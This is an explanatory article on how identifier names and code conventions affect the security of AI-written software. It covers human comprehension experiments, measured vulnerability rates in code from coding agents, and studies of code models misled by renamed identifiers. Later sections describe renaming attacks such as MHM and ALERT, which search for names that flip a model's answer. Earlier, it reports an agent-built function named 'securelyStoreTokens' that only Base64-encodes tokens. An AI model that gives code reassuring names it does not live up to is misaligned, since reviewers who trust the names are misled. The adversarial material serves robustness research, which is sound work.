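# How identifier names and code conventions affect the safety of AI-written software

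## What are identifier names and code conventions, and which safety properties are at stake?

An identifier is the name a programmer gives to a variable, function, class or other part of a program. A code convention is a shared habit of writing code that the programming language does not enforce. Python programmers mostly write `user_name` where Java programmers write `userName`, and many teams agree on an indentation width or a fixed format for comments. Both names and conventions exist for human readers. The computer uses an identifier only to match up the places that refer to the same thing, so its wording doesn't affect what the program does. But AI models that read and write source code receive it as text, including every name and comment. A badly or cleverly chosen name could therefore change the code a model produces, and with it the security of the finished software.

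### One function, three sets of names

This Python function looks up a user in a database by email address:

```python
def find_user(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The next version has placeholder names, which carry no descriptive content:

```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = '" + var1 + "'"
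    return var0.execute(var2).fetchone()
```

And this one has misleading names, which suggest behaviour that the code does not have:

```python
def find_user_safely(db, escaped_email):
    checked_query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE email = '" + escaped_email + "'"
    return db.execute(checked_query).fetchone()
```

All three run identically because Python translates each into the same simple instructions, which join three pieces of text, hand the result to the database, and return the first matching row. `email`, `var1` and `escaped_email` all stand for the second value the caller passes in. The only visible difference would be the names in an error report. The words inside the quotation marks stay the same because they are part of the query and refer to a table and its columns. `execute` and `fetchone` also stay the same because the database library defines them.

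All three versions also paste the caller's text straight into the query, so a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address creates a condition that is true for every user, and the database returns somebody else's record. The usual fix for this flaw, called SQL injection, is to put a question mark in the query and pass the address separately, so that the database treats the address as plain data. In the third version, the name `escaped_email` suggests that somebody has already made the input harmless, but the callers still pass whatever the visitor typed.

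A semantics-preserving renaming turns one version into another. It replaces an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing, so the program behaves exactly as before. If one file still calls `find_user` after the function becomes `func0`, the program stops with an error when it reaches that call. The new name must also not clash with an existing one. Renaming `query` to `db` in the first version would overwrite the database connection with text, and the last line would fail.

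Lookups at run time are harder to spot. The Python testing tool pytest finds test functions by looking for names that begin with `test_`. A program can also build a function's name from pieces of text and then call that function. A renaming that misses such a lookup changes the program's behaviour even though every visible reference looks right. Changing conventions also requires care. A programmer can switch a Python file's indentation from four spaces to two, but removing the indentation breaks the code because Python uses it to mark where blocks begin and end.

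When the conditions hold, renaming lets an experiment isolate the effect of names. The program is otherwise the same, so any systematic change in how a reader interprets it must come from the names.

### How names reach an AI model

A code model is a language model that people use to read, write or judge source code. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `find`, `_user` or an opening bracket. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model's context is all the text it has before it starts writing.

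Unlike Python, this procedure does not strip out names. The three functions above are therefore different inputs and can lead to different probabilities for what comes next. Experiments show that current models react to names, although a model could in principle learn to follow the values and disregard the words. Reliance on names is the degree to which a model's output changes when only the identifiers change.

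A coding agent is a code model that works through a task in steps. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having tools for opening and changing files and for running commands, with the output of each tool going into the model's context. Suppose a user asks, in one sentence, for a password-reset page. The agent might list the project's files, search them for "password", open a few of the matches, write the new page, run the tests and correct an error. By then the context may hold thousands of lines that the user never selected, with names and conventions chosen by whoever wrote them. A keyword search will also tend to turn up files partly because of the names in them.

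Using coding agents is now an ordinary way to write software. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work. They also cite a statement by Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

### What "safe" means for code

Experiments on names bear on several properties of code. The most obvious is the absence of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. The non-profit MITRE numbers the types of mistake behind them in a catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). SQL injection is CWE-89. Log injection, CWE-117, occurs when a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

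Correct behaviour, meaning that the code does what the user asked, is separate from security. In an example from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked the model Kimi-K3 to rebuild a missing file in a Java application that imports archives. The agent wrote 207 lines, devised 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that those checks exposed. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the parser it chose lets an uploaded file determine which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted version of the same parser and passed all the tests.

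Reviewers should also be able to judge the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited applications that AI agents had built almost entirely. One contained a function named `securelyStoreTokens`, which passes login tokens through a second function, `encrypt`, and saves the result in the user's browser. `encrypt` only applies Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A comment beside that code mentions Base64 and a demo, but a reviewer who reads a call to `securelyStoreTokens` in another file sees only the name, which suggests that the tokens are stored securely.

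### How researchers measure security

Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it, looking for insecure patterns or tracing where data flows. It is practical to use on many thousands of samples, but it can miss many weaknesses. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) recount a comparison on code from the assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. The choice of method alone made a fourfold difference, which is a good reason not to compare rates across studies that measured differently.

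Security tests run the program and attack it. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but a failed one rules out very little, since another input might have worked. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the results of such tests as an upper bound on how secure a program is. The tests also have to check the program's behaviour. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues inspected an existing collection of tests and found that many searched the source text instead, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. They rewrote the tests and added a control in which vulnerable code, with the fix pasted in as comments, had to fail. This matters especially for research on names, because renaming identifiers can change the result of a test that matches text but not of one that runs the program.

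Manual review can catch flaws that no rule or test anticipates, but it is slow. Deng and colleagues had AI agents review 200 applications first, and the agents filed 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. A further agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless attack, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently checked every remaining case, confirming 1,186 and rejecting about 8%.

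Whichever method researchers choose, a security score alone can mislead, because a function that does nothing is perfectly secure. If renaming identifiers made a model write broken code half the time, a count of vulnerabilities might well show an improvement. The sensible measure is the share of answers that both work and resist attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In one run of its best-performing setup, which used the older model Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of all solutions worked and 11.8% were both working and secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions were vulnerable.

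Studies of deliberate attacks use another measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct outputs that an attack makes faulty or vulnerable. If 100 answers were correct and renaming identifiers breaks 30 of them, the rate is 30%, regardless of how many other answers were already wrong. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) objects that evaluations report different measures that are hard to compare: attack success rates, vulnerability counts, compliance rates and deployability scores.

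Chance also affects the results, since the same model can give a secure answer and an insecure one to the same request. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 answers per task from each model to reduce this effect, while Wu and colleagues allowed a single attempt, as an ordinary user might. A small difference in one run may not appear in the next, so replication is important. This means that the same researchers or others repeat an experiment to see whether they get the same result.

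### How often AI-written code is vulnerable in 2026

The answer depends heavily on what researchers ask the models to write. The most independent of the large 2026 studies is by Santos de Moura and colleagues, who all work at Ruhr University Bochum and paid for access to commercial models from a $600 budget. They collected 380,800 programs from 32 models on 119 short tasks, each involving a security-relevant operation that the prompt does not flag. Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's answers worked 94% of the time, so roughly 66% were both working and secure. Newer models did better than their predecessors in every family, but all of them still produced some working but insecure code, and log injection remained nearly universal.

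Results are much worse on tasks inside real projects. Wu and colleagues built 450 such tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six coding agents, with specifications that never mention security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% were both working and secure, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Wu and colleagues are from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. Alibaba supplied the computing power, and its model Qwen3.8-Max was tested and also helped write the tests and specifications. It ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign that helping to write them gave it an advantage.

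Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results show the effect of task choice. On the short Bochum tasks, 13% of its answers worked but were insecure, compared with about 64% on the project tasks. The setups also differ in other ways (the second study ran the model as an agent), but I doubt these explain most of the gap, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes touch many lines and files in large projects.

 

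The wording of the request also matters. In the same study, adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the share of results that were both working and secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models retested, and by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with that sentence, the best of the four, GPT-5.6-Sol, reached only 46.2%. Any claim that names can make agents write safer code should be judged against the effect of adding this sentence.

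Companies that sell security products paid for two other widely reported sets of figures. Checkmarx funded one of them, a study by Ilya Kabanov. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the four models in the study produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, and code that both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for 24% to 36% of the time. Checkmarx said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. The results are close to those of Wu and colleagues, but one of Kabanov's two benchmarks came from Zhao and colleagues, and every task in it is a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely. Neither study gives the rate for everyday coding.

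Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 80 single-function tasks and checks that the code compiles, but not that it works. Veracode sells code scanners and grades the code with its own. The average security pass rate was 56% in the summer. In October Veracode (2026) announced 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the number of models had meanwhile grown from 11 to 18, and that Veracode does not explain why the October averages for the four types of flaw come to only 50.4%. The pass rate has probably risen, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

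Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 publicly deployed applications they studied, which were built with Claude Code or Lovable. One of the study's three authors works at Microsoft, which sells a competing coding assistant. The 91% is a share of whole applications, typically thousands of lines long, so it cannot be compared with a rate per task. The average was 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. The study had no matched group of applications written by people, so it does not show whether human programmers would have done better.

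Log injection was the weakest category in Veracode's tests, with models passing only about 12% of the tasks in the summer edition. Veracode argues that a model which sees a single function cannot tell whether a variable holds text from a visitor, so it either cleans the text because of the variable's name or does not clean it at all. This is a conjecture, because Veracode ran no experiment that changed only the names. It did vary the naming across its tasks so that variable names would not reveal the answer too often.

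## How do names affect human programmers?

Human readers also take cues from names. Researchers have studied such cues for decades, and they call a piece of code a beacon if it reveals what the code around it is for. For example, lines that swap two items in a list suggest to an experienced reader that the program is sorting. Avidan and Feitelson report in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017) that Gellenbeck and Cook found in 1991 that meaningful procedure and variable names also work as beacons. A reader who meets `find_user` can guess what the function does before reading its body, and may then read the body mainly to confirm the guess. This saves time when the name is right, but when it is wrong the reader may miss the line that does something else.

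Programmers differ in how much they use beacons. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, found that experienced programmers concentrate on the important areas of a program, while novices hardly distinguish one area from another. An experiment with a broad mix of participants nevertheless suggests that poor names do not hurt experts most.

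### Words, abbreviations and single letters

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues showed twelve short functions to students and professional programmers in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory* (2007). Six were textbook algorithms and six came from production code. Each function had three versions that differed only in their identifiers: full words such as `isPrimeNumber`, abbreviations such as `isPriNum`, and initials such as `pn`. The researchers removed all comments. Participants read a function for a minute or two, described its purpose from memory, and then picked the identifiers they remembered from a list. Of the 128 people who answered at least one question, 80 finished all twelve.

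Two of the researchers graded the descriptions on a scale where 5 meant correct. The average grade was 3.91 for full words, 3.72 for abbreviations and 3.10 for single letters. Only the drop to single letters was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Participants also recognised 72% of the single letters, compared with 81% of the names in each of the other versions.

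The effect varied widely between functions, and only three of the twelve showed a significant effect when analysed individually. One was the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, where descriptions scored 4.98 on average with `isPrimeNumber` and 4.48 with `isPriNum`. The name nearly gives the answer, so the score partly reflects whether participants could repeat it. On quicksort, a famous sorting algorithm, the single-letter version did no worse than the others, presumably because people recognised the algorithm from its structure.

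Uninformative names harmed participants more if they felt less comfortable with the programming languages. This is consistent with what Crosby and colleagues observed. Experts may be better at noticing a helpful name and still need it less, because they can already tell what the code does from its structure. Participants with more years of work and schooling were more confident in their descriptions, but their descriptions were not significantly better. A team that relies on a senior colleague's quick look at unfamiliar code may therefore put too much trust in that colleague's confidence.

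In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked people to find faults, which is closer to a security review. They analysed data from 72 professional C# developers, who each searched six functions about 15 lines long. Three functions contained a semantic defect, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. One, for instance, should have joined two lists but wrote the second list's items to the wrong positions. The other three contained a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Every developer saw all three naming styles, so the comparison does not depend on one group being faster than another.

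The median time to find a semantic defect was 84 seconds with full words, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with single letters. On average, developers found 19% more defects per minute with words. The standardised effect size (the average gain divided by the spread of gains across individuals) was 0.32. If the gains follow a bell curve, about 63 in 100 developers would be faster with words and 37 slower. Naming style made no significant difference for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which developers can spot without understanding the code. This suggests that words help because of their meaning, not because they are easier to see.

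For security, the main limitation is that the experiment measured speed among people who succeeded. The researchers excluded anyone who still had not found a defect after three attempts, which leaves open whether poor names make reviewers miss faults altogether. They also put a comment above each function that explained its purpose and every abbreviation or letter, a luxury that real code seldom offers. To illustrate the problem (they did not test this case), Hofmeister and colleagues give a login function whose last line is:

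```python
return username == user and password == user
```

The line `return username == stored_username and password == stored_username` mistakenly compares the password with the stored username. The mistake is much harder to see when the names are single letters, as in `return u == u1 and p == u1`.

Words worked better than single letters in all the experiments, but the results for abbreviations differed. Lawrie and colleagues found them nearly as good as words, while Hofmeister and colleagues found them no better than letters. The most likely explanation, which Hofmeister and colleagues themselves offer, is that the two teams abbreviated differently. Lawrie and colleagues mostly used conventional abbreviations, such as `len` for length, and asked a professional programmer to abbreviate the ten names that had none. Hofmeister and colleagues mostly kept the first three consonants, so `request`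 became `rqs` and `start` became `str`. At least one of their abbreviated functions therefore contained a misleading name. As Feitelson (2021) objects in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, programmers expect `str` to be a string (a piece of text), but here it was a list of numbers.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, compares the 19% with two more results from 2017. Scanniello and colleagues found no difference in effort or efficiency between abbreviated and full names, and Beniamini and colleagues found no difference in comprehension with single-letter variables. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, add that Scanniello's participants were novices, and cite two further studies that favour full names. Wilson concludes that the question is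 probably not worth worrying about. That seems fair for the choice between `length` and `len`, but less convincing for replacing every descriptive name with a letter, where Lawrie and colleagues measured a clear loss.

Longer names can also be harder to remember. Etgar, Friedman and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Information Content and Length on Name Recollection*, found that people remember short names significantly better when the names contain less information, rather than just being abbreviated. They recommend the shortest name that includes the most relevant information.

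### When the original names mislead

A meaningless name slows readers down, but a misleading one can lead people, and perhaps AI models, to a wrong answer. Avidan and Feitelson found this by accident. They asked nine professional developers at one Israeli company to explain what six methods (functions that belong to a class) from widely used Java libraries do. They hid each method's name so that only the variable names could help.

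For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The rest first saw `a`, `b`, `c` and so on in their place. After these developers gave an answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers showed them the original names of either the parameters (the values that a caller passes in) or the local variables, and later the remaining names. The researchers measured how long each developer took to give a correct explanation.

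The original names clearly helped developers understand three methods. Developers who had them took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a method that reverses part of an array, while those who began with letters in place of names took 7 to 19 minutes. For a method that finds the first match among several pieces of text, the times were 2 to 7 minutes with the original names and 12.5 to 22 minutes for those who began with letters. When the researchers asked which names had been more useful, developers chose the parameter names in 79% of cases.

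The other three methods showed no such benefit, and on two of them developers with the original names made mistakes that nobody else made. One of those two, `replaceChars`, swaps individual characters, so it can turn every "a" into "x" and every "b" into "y" in one call. Its parameters are named `searchChars` and `replaceChars` but are declared as `String`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start concluded that the method replaces one whole string with another and never changed their minds. A third believed this at first. In the other method, `abbreviateMiddle`, which shortens a text by cutting out its middle, a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "string") holds a number. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another gave a wrong answer. Everyone who first saw letters instead of names explained both methods correctly.

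Avidan and Feitelson had not picked these methods for their bad names, and only noticed the problem during the experiment. Since the code comes from popular, well-maintained libraries, misleading names are probably common elsewhere too.

Feitelson and colleagues later summarized this result as showing that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters. The design does not quite support that, because the developers who began with letters eventually saw the original names too. For `replaceChars`, all of them understood the method after seeing the first set of real names. The experiment therefore compared seeing the names immediately with seeing them after several minutes of studying the code. The result fits the idea that people who work through the code first are harder to mislead.

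The numbers are also very small. If two of the eight developers would have misread `replaceChars` whatever names they saw, random assignment would still put both in the group with the original names 21% of the time. The finding is more credible because both developers who misread it gave the same wrong answer, and the names explain that answer. Developers said they had taken `searchChars` and `replaceChars` to mean a search string and a replacement string.

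### Why these experiments are hard to run

Accidentally misleading code also affected a classic experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich. Programmers had to fill in a missing "less than" or "greater than" sign in a program that finds the largest or smallest of several numbers. One version looked for the smallest number but stored the result in a variable named `max`. The only clue to the program's real purpose was that this variable started at a very large value. Soloway and Ehrlich meant to test what happens when a name does not reflect a variable's function. Feitelson argues that the name instead contradicted the function, and that only an unusually careful reader would resolve the contradiction correctly.

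Familiar code causes the opposite problem. Participants who know an algorithm from a textbook answer from memory rather than from the names, as probably happened with quicksort. Changing the algorithm slightly does not solve this, because participants who recognise it will make mistakes by expecting the usual behaviour.

Researchers who remove the meaning from names have to avoid making the code harder to read in other ways. Some have used unrelated words such as `superman`, which distract readers. Others have replaced letters using a cipher, which turned `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into `ecoamKayiEoaikAmKayiEckqmqca`. Readers struggle to tell such strings apart, so any slowdown could come from their appearance rather than the missing meaning. Feitelson prefers consecutive letters of the alphabet, or words that reveal a variable's technical role but not its purpose, such as `num1` and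 `num2` for the base and exponent of a power. Initials can still hint at the meaning, as `pn` does for "prime number" in the work of Lawrie and colleagues.

Samples are usually small because professional developers' time is expensive. Avidan and Feitelson needed about 22 hours of recorded sessions for nine people. With four developers in each group, their statistical test reaches the usual 5% level (allowing for a difference in either direction) only if everyone in one group is faster than everyone in the other. Any overlap counts as "no significant difference", so that result for three of their methods is weak evidence that the names had no effect.

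Results from different teams are also hard to combine. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found no settled definition of what it means to understand code, so each team in effect defines it through the task it sets. Finding a defect quickly, describing a function from memory and explaining it aloud may well draw on different abilities. This could explain some of the disagreement about abbreviations.

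### camelCase and underscores

Conventions can matter even when the words in a name stay the same. *The impact of identifier style on effort and comprehension* (Binkley, Davis and colleagues, 2012) describes several studies that compare camelCase names such as `fullPathname` with underscored ones such as `full_pathname`. They include an experiment that Binkley and others first published in 2009 and a 2010 eye-tracking follow-up by Sharif and Maletic.

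In both experiments, participants read a phrase such as "full pathname" and then had to find the matching identifier among four, each inside a cloud on the screen. The wrong options differed only slightly, for example `full_mathname`. The 2009 experiment used moving clouds and 135 students, some of whom had never programmed. They chose correctly 89% of the time with camelCase and 84% with underscores, but they took longer with camelCase, averaging 3.5 seconds compared with 3.1.

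In a follow-up, Sharif and Maletic tested 15 people at another university, most of whom had learned to program with underscores. This time the clouds stayed still while an eye tracker recorded where each person looked. People again took longer with camelCase, at 5.4 seconds against 4.5 with underscores, and their gaze rested slightly longer on each point. The experiment could not check the earlier difference in accuracy, because participants gave only one wrong answer in total.

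The size of the delay is somewhat uncertain because Sharif and Maletic showed each phrase in only one style. Almost all the extra time came from three-word names, which took 1.8 seconds longer in camelCase. But the three-word names in camelCase were `extendAliasTable` and `movieTheaterTicket`, while those with underscores were `get_next_path` and `read_bedtime_story`. In the 2009 experiment, "extend alias table" had been the hardest phrase in both styles, so the phrases may have caused part of the delay. Binkley and colleagues checked the 2009 data and found no significant difference between the matched three-word phrases, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

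Feitelson raises another problem with questions of this kind, which is that participants can sometimes guess the answer without having read the phrase. For example, only one of the options `fill_pathname`, `full_mathname`, `full_pathname` and `full_pathnum` makes sense as a variable name.

Picking a name out of a cloud is also very different from understanding a program. From all their studies, Binkley and colleagues conclude that on tasks closer to real code, naming style affects experienced developers less, while beginners are more accurate and need less effort with camelCase. These findings don't show that either style is safer, and a team that uses either one consistently is unlikely to lose much.

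### How programmers choose names

A convention about meaning is harder to follow than one about capitals, because people have to use the same words for the same things. People rarely do this on their own. Feitelson and colleagues asked 234 students and professionals to name parts of imaginary programs, such as one about a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They gave many of the descriptions in Hebrew, because people who read an English description tend to copy its words. The median probability that two people would choose the same name was only 6.9%. However, most people understood names that others had chosen.

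Feitelson and colleagues used the answers to derive a three-step method for choosing names: decide which concepts the name should include, choose a word for each, and combine the words. They taught the method to a new group of participants. Two judges compared this group's names with those from the earlier participants and preferred the new group's names by two to one.

*Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) repeated this work with different methods. Feitelson is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent check, but the new methods rule out some errors that an exact repeat would have carried over. In two of the three new experiments, with 71 and 45 participants, people received actual code with meaningless variable names and had to supply better ones. The median probability that two people chose the same name was 6.0%,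 almost the same as before. Experienced developers again chose longer names than students, averaging 9.7 letters against 7.9.

Some details differed from the original study. Names were shorter overall, at 9.8 letters compared with 11.8, and many more were single words. Alpern and colleagues suggest that short, concrete pieces of code need less description than a whole imaginary program. The effect of experience was also specific to students. Inexperienced developers who were no longer students chose names about as long as those chosen by experienced developers.

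A few participants produced misleading names without intending to. Two people gave the name `non_empty` to a list whose purpose was to filter another list. The name describes a check in the code rather than the list's purpose. This mistake is easy to make when somebody names a variable after the most visible operation nearby.

The third experiment divided 150 people into three equal groups. One group received no advice, one read that long, detailed names make code easier to understand, and one learned the three-step method. Judges picking the best of three names chose the method group's name 41.3% of the time, the long-names group's 30.9%, and the no-advice group's 27.7%. Other judges graded each name out of ten. The method group averaged 6.2, and the other two groups each averaged 5.6.

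The method therefore helped again, but by a smaller margin. Judges preferred its names to those of the group without advice by about three to two, although they chose among three names this time and between two in the original, so the margins are not strictly comparable. Asking for long names had almost no effect, and the people who read that advice did not write longer names. The judges assessed how well a name explained a variable's role. Nobody tested whether readers of the better names made fewer mistakes, so the 2024 work is not a new test of the results of Lawrie, Hofmeister or Avidan and their colleagues.

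### Do bad names lead to bad code?

Butler, Wermelinger and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Influence of Identifier Names on Code Quality*, studied existing Java programs instead of running an experiment. They had found earlier that classes with flawed identifiers, meaning names that break common naming guidelines, also tend to have problems that static analysis detects. In the 2010 paper they found the same association for individual methods.

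The association between poor names and faulty code does not show that better names would prevent the faults, because it has other plausible explanations. A programmer in a hurry may choose careless names and also forget to check the input. A method that does five unrelated things is hard to name well and is also more likely to contain mistakes. In both cases, improving the names afterwards would leave the faults in place.

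If bad names cause flaws in human-written code, it must be because somebody misreads a name and then writes or approves a faulty change. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of programmers the same project with different names, asking both for the same change, and counting the vulnerabilities in the results. None of the experiments described here did this. Static analyser warnings would be a poor substitute for that count, because many concern maintainability or style rather than security.

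The association can still be useful without being causal. Butler and colleagues also examined whether particular naming flaws could serve as an easily checked sign of problems in code. A team with limited time for review might reasonably start with the badly named files, even if renaming the variables would fix nothing.

### Names that warn and rules that the compiler enforces

Some names exist specifically to prevent mistakes. In his 2005 essay *Making Wrong Code Look Wrong*, the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed marking text on a website according to whether it is safe to display. Text from a visitor may contain code that the browser would run, so the program has to escape it first, which means replacing characters such as `<` so that the browser treats them as ordinary text. In Spolsky's scheme, every variable with unescaped text begins with `us`, for "unsafe string", and every variable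 with escaped text begins with `s`. In Python this might look as follows:

```python
usName = request["name"]
sName = escape(usName)
page.write(sName)
```

If somebody writes `page.write(usName)` instead, a reviewer can see the mistake on that line, without finding out where the text came from. But the program still runs, so the convention only works if everyone knows it, applies it correctly and notices when others don't. The naming experiments suggest that a team would have to agree on such prefixes explicitly, because programmers will not choose the same ones on their own.

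React, a widely used library for building web pages, escapes text by default. To insert raw HTML, a programmer has to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The name is hard to overlook in a review and easy to search for, but React does not check whether the HTML is harmless. The warning is also easily lost. If a programmer puts the property inside a component called `FormattedText`, everyone who uses that component sees only the reassuring name.

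The programming language Rust goes further with a keyword called `unsafe`. Certain operations, such as reading memory through an unchecked address, must be inside a block that begins with this word. Otherwise the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, rejects them. Programmers therefore can't leave the warning out by accident, as they could with Spolsky's prefix. However, the compiler doesn't check that these operations are used correctly inside the block, so the programmer is still responsible for their safety.

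A type can enforce more than a label. This Rust module, simplified to escape only two characters, defines a type for escaped text:

```rust
mod html {
    pub struct Escaped(String);

    pub fn escape(raw: &str) -> Escaped {
        Escaped(raw.replace('&', "&amp;").replace('<', "&lt;"))
    }

    pub fn show(text: Escaped) {
        println!("{}", text.0);
    }
}
```

The function `show` accepts only a value of type `Escaped`, and code outside the module can obtain one only by calling `escape`. If a programmer passes a visitor's text straight to `show`, the program does not compile.

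Renaming `usName` to `var0` removes all the protection of Spolsky's convention, but if `Escaped` is renamed to `Type0` everywhere, the compiler still rejects exactly the same mistakes. However, the compiler checks only that the text went through `escape`, not that `escape` works correctly. If somebody changed that function to return the text untouched, everything would still compile and `Escaped` would be a misleading name, much like `securelyStoreTokens`, the name of a function that Deng and colleagues found.

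None of the experiments above tested a warning name, but Avidan and Feitelson made one relevant observation. In the method that reverses part of an array, the end position is exclusive, so the method stops one item before it. The code shows this by subtracting 1. All six developers who began with letters missed this detail until the researchers revealed the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. One of them said he had seen the subtraction from the start but had misinterpreted it. A precise name can therefore draw attention to a detail that people would otherwise miss, though this group was small.

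In `replaceChars`, the parameter types could have made clear some of what the names did not. Some developers suggested declaring the parameters as arrays of characters instead of strings. The declaration would then have matched the names, and the Java compiler would have rejected any call that passed an ordinary string.

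## How far do AI models rely on names when they read code?

Misleading names led some human programmers to wrong answers, and they can do the same to AI models. But an experiment that only renames identifiers and counts mistakes cannot show that the names misled the model, because a model may make more mistakes for two reasons.

If a model describes `find_user` less accurately after the function is renamed `func0`, it may only have lost an accurate cue that any sensible reader would use. But if the function is renamed `delete_user` and the model says it deletes a user, the name has misled the model, since the code plainly does something else. This matters more for security because whoever picks the false name can steer the model towards a particular mistake. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check whether the wrong answers move towards the meaning of the false name.

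Early researchers mostly tested whether renaming identifiers could break a model at all. They usually targeted models such as CodeBERT (2020), which they trained further for narrow tasks such as detecting defects. An attack program swapped identifiers, checked how the model's answer changed, and kept trying names until the answer flipped. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) lists two notable examples: MHM, which finds replacements by a form of random sampling, and ALERT, which uses an evolutionary search. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test code models with changes that preserve a program's behaviour. All 45 examine whether the model's answers stay stable. Renaming attacks show the worst case but reveal little about the effect of ordinary names,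 because the attack program selects each name for the damage it does.

### One program under four sets of names

Shen and colleagues' test, Face/Off, presents the same program in four versions rather than searching for damaging names. One version keeps the original names, one replaces them with words of similar meaning, one uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and one takes its names from an unrelated program. The borrowed names are matched by type and order, so the first parameter gets the name of the other program's first parameter. Nobody checked that the two programs do different things, so a few of the names meant to mislead may fit by accident. Names that come from outside the code, such as `execute` in the database example, stay the same.

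Shen and colleagues tested the models on four tasks: judging whether a description fits a function, finding the right function for a description, summarising a function in one sentence, and completing a half-written function. The first three tasks used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code with its documentation. For completion, they used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. They removed the problem descriptions, leaving only the first line of each function and the beginning of its body.

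The tests covered GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, along with smaller models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results come from models well behind current ones.

On the matching task, every large model did worse with each step away from the original names. GPT-4o-mini judged 88.3% of the pairs correctly with the original names, 84.7% with similar words, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with misleading names. In most of the extra mistakes, the model rejected a correct description. This could mean that the false names misled it, or only that it could no longer find the words it expected.

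The completion results separate the two possibilities better. They give the share of completed functions that passed the tests:

| Model | Original names | Similar words | Placeholder names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

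Misleading names lowered the success rate by 11 to 29 percentage points, or 17% to 34% of its original value. Placeholders lowered it by at most about 4 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them, though by at most five of HumanEval's 164 problems. This suggests that misleading names do harm beyond removing useful information, since placeholders remove it too and should otherwise have lowered the success rate about as much.

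All four models also did worse with similar words than with placeholders. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because a near-synonym has its own associations, unlike a placeholder such as `var0`, but they did not test this explanation.

### Do the mistakes follow the false names?

To check whether the models' mistakes followed the misleading names, Shen and colleagues showed each model a function with two descriptions. One was correct, and the other described the unrelated program the misleading names came from. The model had to choose one, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

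GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly 92.84% of the time with the original names and 52.39% with the misleading ones, which is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98.98% to 76.11%. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, to 73.27% and 78.66%.

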